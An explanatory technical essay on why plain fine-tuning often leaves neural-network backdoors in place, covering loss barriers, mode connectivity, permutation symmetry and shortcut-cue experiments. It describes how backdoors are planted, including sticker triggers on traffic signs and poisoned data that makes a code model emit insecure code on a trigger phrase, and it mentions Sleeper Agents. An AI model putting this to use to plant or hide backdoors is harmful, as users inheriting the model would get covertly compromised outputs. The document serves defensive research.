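# Loss Basins, Mode Connectivity and Why Fine-Tuning Can Leave a Backdoor in Place

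## Backdoors, fine-tuning and loss basins

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or condition. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. Training a large network is expensive, so many users download one that somebody else trained and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue the training for a while on a smaller dataset of their own. If the first trainer planted a backdoor, or used data that an outsider had tampered with to create one, the user inherits it. Fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor. One geometric explanation is that fine-tuning ends in the same region of low loss where it began, and can't easily reach a backdoor-free network there.

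### Two examples and two measures

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard image example in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs on the original images plus copies with a Post-it-sized sticker at the bottom of the sign, and they relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

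The user normally fixes the architecture, so an attacker can't build one network to read signs, another to detect the trigger sticker, and a switch between them. Training has to fit both tasks into one set of weights. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Suppose an attacker contributes examples to the training data of a model that writes code. The examples pair ordinary requests with sound code, and requests containing one odd phrase with code that has a security hole. The trained model then writes sound code unless a request contains the phrase. The Sleeper Agents experiments used backdoors of roughly this kind.

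Safety researchers also use backdoored models as stand-ins for models with hidden goals, because the unwanted behaviour in both doesn't appear during ordinary testing. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenter chose the trigger and can check whether it still works. Nobody would have that advantage with a goal that arose on its own in training.

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Neither means much without the other. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network from scratch on 50 clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its attack success rate was a harmless 2.1%, but its clean accuracy was 20%,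 so the network was useless. A user with only clean data can measure clean accuracy but learns nothing about the attack success rate.

### The defender's puzzle

According to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024), a defender usually has a small set of clean examples and a model that may contain a backdoor, but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target label. The simplest remedy is plain fine-tuning, which continues gradient training on the clean examples with no added term aimed at the backdoor.

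Fine-tuning on clean data varies a great deal in how well it removes backdoors. Zhao and colleagues put a patch in the corner of 10% of the training images, which produced attack success rates close to 100%, and then fine-tuned on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell below 3% for every amount of clean data they tried, from 50 images to 2,500, although with 50 images clean accuracy also dropped to 46%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fine-tuning on 250 clean images left the attack success rate at 63%, with clean accuracy at 89%. The attack success rate was 7% with 1,000 images but 14% with 2,500. The two experiments used different architectures, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the dataset alone.

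Gu and colleagues had already seen a backdoor partly survive when they adapted their American traffic sign classifier to Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger sticker, while a network without a backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. But they retrained only the final, fully connected layers. The neurons that respond to the sticker were in earlier layers, which the retraining did not change.

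In a harder test, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on all the clean samples available to them, to rule out a shortage of data as the reason the backdoor survives. The attack success rate still stayed high for most of the four attacks they tried. The exception was the BadNets patch, so the simplest kind of trigger was also the easiest to train away, at least in that experiment. Removing a corner patch is therefore weak evidence that a defence works against other backdoors.

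### Loss along a straight line

θ denotes the full list of a network's weights, often many millions of numbers, and L(θ) denotes its loss, which is low when the network's predictions match the labels in some dataset and high when they don't. Each choice of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss is the height at that point. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the point downhill in small steps, each computed from a few examples. Strictly, a minimizer is a point at the bottom. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in its practical sense, for any point where the loss is below some small number ε.

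To compare two trained networks of the same architecture, with weights θ₀ and θ₁, researchers blend them:

θ(t) = (1−t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for t between 0 and 1.

At t = 0 this is the first network, at t = 1 the second, and at t = ½ every weight is the average of its two values. A blend may not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. To check, one evaluates the loss at a series of values of t and looks for a rise. The size of the rise is the loss barrier, which researchers measure in two ways.

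Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, took the highest error on the line and subtracted the mean of the errors at its ends. In terms of loss:

B_avg = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)].

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtracted the straight interpolation between the two endpoint losses instead, point by point:

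B_line = max over t of { L(θ(t)) − [(1−t)L(θ₀) + tL(θ₁)] }.

The two numbers are the same when the endpoints have equal loss, but they can differ otherwise, as in this invented path with losses of 0.10 and 0.50 at its ends.

| t | Loss at θ(t) | Straight interpolation | Height above interpolation | Height above endpoint average (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
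| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

The barrier is 0.25 by the first convention and 0.15 by the second. If the bump is flattened so that the loss climbs evenly from 0.10 to 0.50, the second convention gives zero, but the first still gives 0.20 because the worse endpoint is itself above the average. The first convention's barrier, B_avg, is always at least half the gap between the endpoint losses. Entezari and colleagues preferred the second convention, their own, because it counts a loss that changes linearly between the endpoints as having no barrier.

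Both conventions are still in use. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses the straight interpolation, while *BUMP* (2026) uses the average, provided that the endpoints have roughly equal loss. Two runs of the same training recipe usually meet this condition, but a backdoored checkpoint (the weights from which fine-tuning or repair starts) and its fine-tuned copy may well not, so for them it is worth checking which formula was used to calculate a reported barrier.

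Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line and accepted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points. Entezari and colleagues reported the value at the midpoint, because for their pairs of independently trained networks it gave almost the same answer as the whole line. It is less clear that the midpoint is enough for a checkpoint and its descendant, because the two ends are not symmetric.

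The straight line matters because curved paths of low loss are too easy to find. Earlier work had shown that training can usually find one between any two minimizers, so if curved paths counted, nearly every trained network would belong to the same basin. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, criticized the loose use of "basin" and proposed a formal definition. They define a basin as a convex set of weights, meaning that the line segment between any two members stays inside the set. The loss of a typical member is within a small ε of the set's average, and just beyond the edge the loss is on average at least 2ε higher. These conditions can rarely be checked in millions of dimensions, so in practice a loss basin is a region in which straight lines between solutions meet no loss barrier, and the evidence for one is a handful of such lines.

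### Two losses over the same weights

The definitions so far speak of "the" loss, but a backdoored model has at least two that matter. The clean loss is the loss on untriggered inputs x with their correct labels y. The backdoor loss is the loss on the same inputs with the trigger Δ added, scored against the attacker's label ŷ:

L_clean(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

L_bd(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x+Δ), ŷ)

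Here f_θ is the network and ℓ is the penalty on a single example. The backdoor loss L_bd is low while the backdoor works, so a defender wants it high. Wei and colleagues write the ideal objective as minimizing L_clean − L_bd. A defender who doesn't know Δ or ŷ can't compute L_bd, and plain fine-tuning minimizes only L_clean.

The clean loss and the backdoor loss are two surfaces over the same space of weights. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the clean loss, and any change in the backdoor loss is a side effect. The clean loss may be completely flat in some directions, so clean data provides no gradient along them, even if a few steps that way would destroy the backdoor. With a barrier, the clean loss rises between the starting weights and a backdoor-free solution, so ordinary training would have to increase the loss before it could reduce it. Both obstacles leave the backdoor in place, and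 they can't be told apart by the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

Whether two models are in the same basin can only be judged relative to a particular dataset. Suppose that along the line from a backdoored checkpoint to a repaired model, the clean loss stays at 0.10 while the backdoor loss climbs from 0.05 to 6. On clean data, the two models share a basin. On triggered inputs with the attacker's labels, the question doesn't apply because the repaired model isn't a minimizer. On a poisoned training set with nine clean examples for each triggered one, the loss rises from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Whether that counts as a barrier depends on how a barrier is defined and how the loss rises along the line.

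### Reordered neurons

Some barriers have nothing to do with what the networks compute. Take a hidden layer of two neurons acting on a single number x:

f(x) = v₁·σ(w₁x) + v₂·σ(w₂x), where σ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

If w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, only the first neuron is active for positive x and only the second for negative x, and f(x) = x in both cases. Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives w₁ = v₁ = −1 and w₂ = v₂ = 1. This only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the function is unchanged. However, the two networks are far apart in weight space, and halfway between them every weight is zero, so the midpoint network outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to reproduce x on the inputs 1 and −1, with squared error as the loss, both ends have loss 0 and the midpoint has loss 1, which is a large barrier between two copies of the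 same function.

Permutation symmetry means that reordering a layer's neurons, with matching changes in the adjoining layers, doesn't change the network's function. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) describe this for a general layer using a permutation matrix P. P multiplies the layer's incoming weights and biases, and its transpose undoes the reordering in the next layer's weights. By their count, a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings.

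Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these reorderings account for most barriers between independently trained networks, so that most SGD solutions would share one basin after suitable permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues then found permutations that removed the barrier between two image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10. But Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that this evidence supports connecting networks only in pairs, with a new permutation for each pair. It doesn't establish that one reordering per network would connect them all at once.

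For backdoors, permutation symmetry mainly causes false alarms. A loss barrier between two independently trained models may only reflect a difference in neuron order, so one has to try realigning the neurons before interpreting the barrier. This is much less of a concern for a fine-tuned copy, because it inherits the neuron order of its starting checkpoint.

### The account as a chain of claims

According to the basin account, backdoors persist through plain fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model is linearly connected to the checkpoint it started from, and linearly connected models share mechanisms, meaning that they rely on the same features of the input. A response to a trigger is one such mechanism, so the fine-tuned model keeps it.

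The argument builds on work by Lubana and colleagues, who studied spurious cues, such as a small box whose position in the image reveals the label, rather than an attacker's trigger. They call two models mechanistically similar when both are insensitive to the same set of changes in the input, and they concluded that plain fine-tuning on cue-free data can fail to remove a model's reliance on the cue. The first step of their argument draws on Neyshabur and colleagues, who found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned from one pre-trained model.

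The second link is the doubtful one. Lubana and colleagues conjectured that models which *cannot* be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, must be mechanistically dissimilar. The chain needs the converse, that connected models must be similar, which doesn't follow. They acknowledge that their claims leave room for linear connections between models that work in different ways. The dataset used to measure connectivity also matters. If it includes triggered inputs with the attacker's labels, then both endpoints have low loss on those inputs and the backdoor has survived by definition. If it contains only clean data, the second link is an empirical claim about networks that could be false.

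## Why fine-tuned models stay connected to their starting checkpoint

The basin account's first claim, that fine-tuning leaves a model linearly connected to its starting checkpoint, has more evidence than its second. But most of that evidence is indirect. Researchers have mostly measured loss along the line between siblings, which are models trained from copies of the same checkpoint, while the claim concerns the line between a checkpoint and a model fine-tuned from it.

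### Curved paths between unrelated networks

In 2018, two groups independently found that paths of low loss connect networks trained separately. Researchers had usually pictured each trained network at the bottom of its own valley. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The worst error was 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet, both designs in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Garipov and colleagues then replaced the line with two segments that met at a bend, and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low along the whole path. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along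 this new path.

The other group, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, borrowed a method from molecular physics in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks, moved each one at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and inserted more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high. Loss along the finished path was essentially as low as at its ends, although test error rose slightly. They suggested that minima are points in a single connected region of low loss.

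These curves suggest that a path of low clean loss probably connects a backdoored network to some independently trained network without the backdoor. But both methods started with both endpoints, and Draxler and colleagues estimate that each run of their search took about as much computation as training the network once. Plain fine-tuning has only the starting point, and where the clean loss is flat, it gives fine-tuning no direction to move in.

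### How early training settles the destination

Straight paths of low loss are rarer, and Frankle and colleagues worked out when in training they appear. Their procedure, which they call instability analysis, has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, each with its own random data order and its own random alterations of the images.
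3. Interpolate between the two finished networks and record the barrier in error.
4. Repeat with other values of k, and find the smallest one at which the barrier disappears.

Each result is an average over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders. The table gives the split points at which the barrier in test error had disappeared. An iteration is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

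| Network | Dataset | Split point | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the two copies were trained from initialization (k = 0), every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing somewhere on the straight line between the copies' final weights. So a different data order is enough to send two identical untrained networks to weights that no straight low-loss line connects. It is no longer enough if the network is trained briefly before it is copied.

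On the training data, which SGD uses to update the weights, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared later than on the test data. For Inception-v3, the barrier on the training data remained at every split point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

The result depended on the state of the network at the split, not on how much training remained. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 because copies that split late have less time to drift apart. They gave the copies a full-length training run whatever the value of k, with the learning rate schedule reset to the beginning. (The learning rate multiplies the gradient to set the size of each update.) The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

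Later work supports this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances in an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and reports the same fall in loss on the line. It also reports that the curvature of the loss still varies along the line when the loss has become nearly flat.

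A finished model is far past this early phase. However, Frankle and colleagues kept training their copies on the same images for the same task, and fine-tuning usually changes both the data and the task.

### Fine-tuned siblings and networks trained from scratch

To test what happens when the data change, Neyshabur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four other datasets. One was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. The other three were the photographs ("real"), clip art and quick hand-drawn sketches ("quickdraw") from DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in several styles. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights on each dataset. Every run used 50,000 training images.

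Two networks fine-tuned from the ImageNet checkpoint generally had no barrier between them, and some blends of their weights were slightly more accurate than either network. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier. It was slightly smaller, but still large, when both started from the same random weights, which fits Frankle and colleagues' finding for k = 0. On CheXpert, the barrier between scratch-trained networks appeared at both learning rates tested, 0.1 and 0.02.

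Neyshabur and colleagues also extended the line beyond its two ends to estimate the size of the basin. For photographs, test error inside the basin averaged 21.1%, typically deviating by less than 0.4 percentage points, and the two fine-tuned networks lay near the edge. Two networks trained from scratch would not share a basin under any reasonable tolerance.

A mixed pair, with one network fine-tuned and the other trained from scratch, had very little in common internally. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1. On CheXpert, after the first block of layers, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 and a mixed pair 0.001. They concluded that training from scratch ends in a different basin from fine-tuning. The distances in weight space mostly point the same way:

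| Target data | Two fine-tuned networks | Two trained from scratch | Fine-tuned network to checkpoint | Scratch-trained network to checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 | 598 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 | 812 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 | 785 |
| Real | 193 | 815 | 165 | 797 |

The DomainNet sets share their 345 classes, so Neyshabur and colleagues could also blend networks fine-tuned on different styles, such as clip art and photographs. Again they found no barrier, and accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They inferred that the networks for all three styles share one basin. This matters for backdoors because a defender's clean data will rarely match the attacker's training data.

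A low-loss path between two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint does not guarantee one between the checkpoint and either model. The ImageNet checkpoint has no trained output layer for X-rays or sketches, so its loss on those tasks isn't low, and researchers can't draw a line from it in the usual way. The line between the two fine-tuned models doesn't pass near the checkpoint either. In the photograph experiment, each model ended about 165 from the checkpoint and the two were 193 apart. If both had moved equally far, the closest point on the line between them was about 133 from the checkpoint.

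There is some direct evidence. On CheXpert, where long training led to overfitting, Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between the best and final weights of a single run. They found no barrier in a fine-tuning run and a small one in a run from scratch. For a language model, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning ended inside the original model's basin in all the common settings tested. A backdoored classifier keeps its output layer when a defender fine-tunes it on its original task, so it is easy to measure directly whether a barrier separates the weights before and after fine-tuning.

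### What keeps siblings together

Distance is the most obvious candidate. Let d be the distance between two networks, and suppose that the loss nowhere bends downward more sharply than some number β. Along the line, the second derivative of the loss with respect to t is then at least −βd². A curve with that property can rise above the straight interpolation between its ends by at most βd²·t(1−t)/2, which is largest at the midpoint, so

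B_line ≤ βd²/8.

Halving the distance cuts this ceiling to a quarter. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, similarly argues that models with a common pre-trained starting point end up closer together, which tightens its guarantee for averaging them. It calls this shared starting point the most important factor behind connectivity in large language models.

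The formula explains the photograph results well enough. Scratch-trained networks were 4.2 times as far apart as fine-tuned ones, so at equal β their ceiling is about 18 times higher. On CheXpert, the scratch-trained networks were only 1.3 times as far apart, which raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.6, yet they had a clear barrier and the fine-tuned networks had none. Something besides distance must differ. The loss may curve more sharply between the scratch-trained networks, or their neurons may have ended up in different orders, in which case part of the barrier is an artifact of permutation symmetry.

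Short training helps keep d small, but it isn't necessary. Frankle and colleagues split a ResNet-20 into copies after 3% of training, and the copies stayed connected through the remaining 97%. Neyshabur and colleagues' models also stayed connected after 200 epochs of fine-tuning on CheXpert, well into overfitting.

Pre-trained features that already suit the new task should also reduce how far the weights move, since there is less to relearn. Neyshabur and colleagues tested how much the features matter by shuffling blocks of the target images, in the extreme case single pixels, which makes any learned visual feature useless. Pre-trained weights lost much of their advantage in final accuracy on photographs and clip art. But they still trained much faster than random weights, which the researchers attributed to low-level image statistics that shuffling doesn't change. The experiment was meant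 to explain transfer rather than connectivity, so it supports the idea about relearning only indirectly.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds another possible cause, which is that modern language models have many more weights than they need to fit their data (overparameterization). It also warns that neither this nor a long shared training history guarantees that arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints can be blended safely.

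### What separates them

Fine-tuning from too early a checkpoint is the best-documented way to lose the connection. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from a series of checkpoints saved during ImageNet training. For photographs and clip art, final accuracy improved with later starting checkpoints up to about epoch 60, while for quickdraw it levelled off at about epoch 10. They inferred from these accuracies that early checkpoints lie outside the final basin and later ones inside it, but a plateau in accuracy could have other causes.

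A very large learning rate can also move a model out of its starting basin, since each update moves the weights further and can carry them past a rise in loss that small steps would not cross. The rate required depends on the network. Copies of ResNet-20 that split at iteration 2,000 trained for another 30,000 iterations at a rate of 0.1 before the rate was first reduced, and they still ended up connected. When Frankle and colleagues deleted most of the weights and trained the rest from their initial values, copies trained at 0.1 had a loss barrier between them and copies trained at 0.01 didn't, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The amount of deletion also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

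When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.1, the run on CheXpert failed to converge, and the run on quickdraw did much worse than the one at a lower rate. A network that never reaches low loss hasn't moved to a better basin. A learning rate high enough to escape the attacker's basin may therefore also destroy the pre-training that made the model useful to the defender.

### Optimizers, architectures and generative models

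The result for siblings has held up in later tests. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) finds no significant drop in training or test accuracy between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Siblings trained by very different methods are a harder case. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models post-trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. Accuracy changed smoothly between the two models, and blends of their weights were often at least as accurate as the models themselves. The test used three blends on each line between models and measured accuracy rather than loss, so it could have missed a narrow rise in loss.

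Much of the other recent work studies networks with no shared training, so it is more relevant to the curves of 2018 than to fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 language models from scratch with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which use different rules to turn gradients into weight updates. For pairs trained with the same optimizer, barriers on the straight line ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 across five text collections. A path with one bend reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. Loss also stayed low on a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they listed.

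They also proved that two solutions can be separated by a loss barrier that no path avoids. In a constructed example with only two hidden neurons, every continuous path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution passes through a squared-error loss of at least ½. The example depends on the network being very narrow, and wide two-layer networks behave differently in their theory. It therefore shows that such barriers are possible but doesn't suggest that they are common in large models.

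Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2, have symmetries beyond the neuron reorderings found in simpler networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) argues that accounting for these can lower or even remove the straight-line barrier between separately trained models. Zhang and colleagues started from its alignment procedure and still found a substantial barrier until they added the bend, so alignment doesn't always remove the barrier. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity across many versions of mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of their specialised parts. Its method also includes an algorithm for matching the parts of the two networks.

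There is less evidence for generative models. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) built winding low-loss paths between two independently trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and between two models that match pictures with captions. Their method moves a few layers at a time towards the other model and retrains after each move. Moving all the layers at once failed. They tested only one pair of models of each kind and no fine-tuned copies, so for diffusion models the first link remains an extrapolation from classifiers and language models.

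Some recent papers state the finding more strongly than the experiments support. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) credits Neyshabur and colleagues with a "theorem" that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint remain in its basin, even on different tasks or with different training settings. Their evidence was a set of measurements on one architecture and four target datasets, and one of their settings didn't converge. The 2026 paper then deduces that these models are linearly connected, but its proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

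### Low loss leaves room for different behaviour

The loss along all of these lines was measured on ordinary inputs, and even on those inputs, networks along a line with flat loss can behave differently. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a low-loss curve with those of a network further along. Once the second network was at least 40% of the way along, the averaged predictions were as accurate as those from averaging the two independently trained ends, which can only happen if the networks make different mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuned siblings also made different mistakes. On clip art, about 16% of each sibling's errors were on images that the other got right, compared with about 13% for networks trained from scratch. The siblings disagreed on fewer images in total, but mainly because they made fewer errors.

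The clean loss constrains the model's behavior on triggered inputs much less, because it isn't computed on them. Testing whether a backdoor survives along one of these lines requires a second measurement at the same points, with the trigger added to the inputs.

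## Whether a connected model must keep the same shortcut

The basin account's second claim is that linearly connected models rely on the same input features. Most of the evidence for this comes from Lubana and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers that had learned a shortcut.

### Invariance and mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues treat every input as the product of separate factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the rest alone, for example by moving the same plane from a sky to a field. A model is invariant to an intervention when its average loss stays the same:

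L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D with factor i set to α).

D is the dataset, and α runs over the values that the factor can take. The labels stay fixed, so if the loss goes up, the model was using that factor. I(θ) is the set of interventions to which model θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

This definition treats invariance as all or nothing. A model that follows a shortcut on 90% of images and one that follows it on 30% both fail the test for invariance, so they count as similar in that respect. The result also depends on which interventions the researcher tries. A backdoored model and a clean one differ under the intervention "add the trigger", but a researcher who leaves it out may class them as similar, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it.

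### Images with a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to three image datasets to get models with known shortcuts. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3×3-pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In the third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing from a matching class. They also varied the share of training images that carried the cue.

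A box in a fixed place is much easier to learn than the shape of a cat, and networks tend to learn the easier cue. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images with several cues that predicted the label equally well. The networks still relied more on some cues, such as colour, and solutions based on those cues were far more abundant in weight space.

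Four versions of the test images reveal what a network uses:

- Cue present: the box is where the label says it should be.
- Cue absent: the picture has no box.
- Cue randomized: the picture matches the label, but the box is in a random place.
- Image randomized: the box matches the label, but the picture behind it comes from a random class.

Lubana and colleagues first compared two networks trained separately, one with cues and one without. They found a loss barrier on the straight line between the two, even after realigning the neurons. A simple low-loss curve connected them, but a curve trained on one version of the images didn't stay accurate on the others.

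### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

The main experiment is closer to what a defender does. Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on the original images, which had none. They tried several initial learning rates and divided the rate by ten at epoch 40 and again at epoch 80.

When only some of the training images carried the cue, a network fine-tuned at a small or medium learning rate stayed linearly connected to its starting checkpoint on images with cues, and it responded to the altered test images much as it had before. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network became invariant to the cue.

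When the cue predicted the label perfectly, fine-tuning also led to a barrier and a changed mechanism, even at a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues explain that these networks had learned to ignore the pictures, so fine-tuning had nothing to reuse and had to build a new way of classifying them. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't always stop training. Plain fine-tuning reached the other side because it was lowering the loss on images without cues and didn't have to follow the straight line.

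In a second experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and kept the other 2,500, which had no cues, for fine-tuning. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in percent, when 90% of the 47,500 training images carried the cue. The last row is for a network trained from random weights on only the 2,500 clean images.

| Training on the 2,500 clean images | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
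|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small rate (0.001) | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuning, medium rate (0.01) | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| New last layer, other layers frozen | 59.3 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| From scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

The 90.7% in the first row is a bad result because it shows that the network fine-tuned at the small rate relied on the box. When the picture is random, only the box indicates the label, so a network that ignores the box should be right about 10% of the time, as the network trained from scratch was. When the box was in a random place, the fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 15.3%, although the picture showed the right answer. It classified 64.7% of images correctly when there was no box, so it had learned to use the pictures but stopped using them when a box appeared. This is close to how a backdoor behaves, with the image-randomized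 score corresponding to the attack success rate.

The medium rate cut that score roughly in half. Under the all-or-nothing definition, this network is no more invariant to the cue than the first, although it clearly behaves differently. Lubana and colleagues report these networks' accuracies but not their barriers, so it is unclear whether a network that partly loses the shortcut also partly loses its connection.

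On CIFAR-10, how much of the shortcut survived medium-rate fine-tuning also depended on the share of training images with the cue. As that share rose from 60% to 90%, the image-randomized score after fine-tuning fell from 83.4% to 46.6%. Networks that saw more cues had probably learned less about the pictures, so they had more left to learn and fine-tuning changed them more. With the small rate, the score stayed at about 90% regardless of the share. The pattern didn't hold on Dominoes, where the medium-rate score stayed between 56% and 61%.

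### Which way the inference runs

Lubana and colleagues conjectured from these results that if two models are not linearly connected, they use different mechanisms. Equivalently, mechanistically similar models can always be linearly connected. The basin account needs the converse, that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar.

Two models can be connected by a path of zero training loss without relying on the same input, as a two-weight model shows. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, and so does every blend (1−t, t), because (1−t)x₁ + tx₂ = x₁ when x₁ = x₂. The loss is therefore zero along the whole line, but the first model uses only x₁ and the second only x₂, so changing x₂ alone makes the second model wrong and leaves the first correct. Lubana and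 colleagues themselves give linear systems like this one as an example.

Other accounts of the work make a stronger claim. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier abstract of the same research, says outright that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar. According to a LessWrong post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, the later paper showed this for fully trained vision models. The fine-tuning results fit that claim, since the networks that stayed connected also kept relying on the cue. But these results come from a few architectures with artificial cues, so they don't show that the pattern must hold elsewhere.

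### What the one-hidden-layer proof covers

Lubana and colleagues also give a proof for a small network, and it is more useful to the basin account than the conjecture is. The network has one hidden layer of N neurons, and its output is their average:

f(x) = (1/N)·[σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_N·x)],

with σ again setting negative values to 0. Assume that two trained versions fit the data exactly and that the loss is zero along the line between them.

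The first step is to show that the same neurons must be active at both ends of the line for every training example. Zero loss means that the output for each example is constant along the line. Each neuron's contribution is straight except where the neuron switches on or off, and there it can only bend upward. The bends therefore can't cancel each other, so the sum is constant only if no neuron switches.

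Each feature in the proof is a single number that predicts one of two classes. The simplest kind separates the classes with one threshold, while a more complex kind has five bands of values that alternate between the classes. A network needs differently placed neurons for the bands than for the single threshold, and these neurons are active on a different share of the examples. So if two networks rely on features of unequal complexity, no reordering of neurons makes their active neurons match, and the networks can't be linearly connected.

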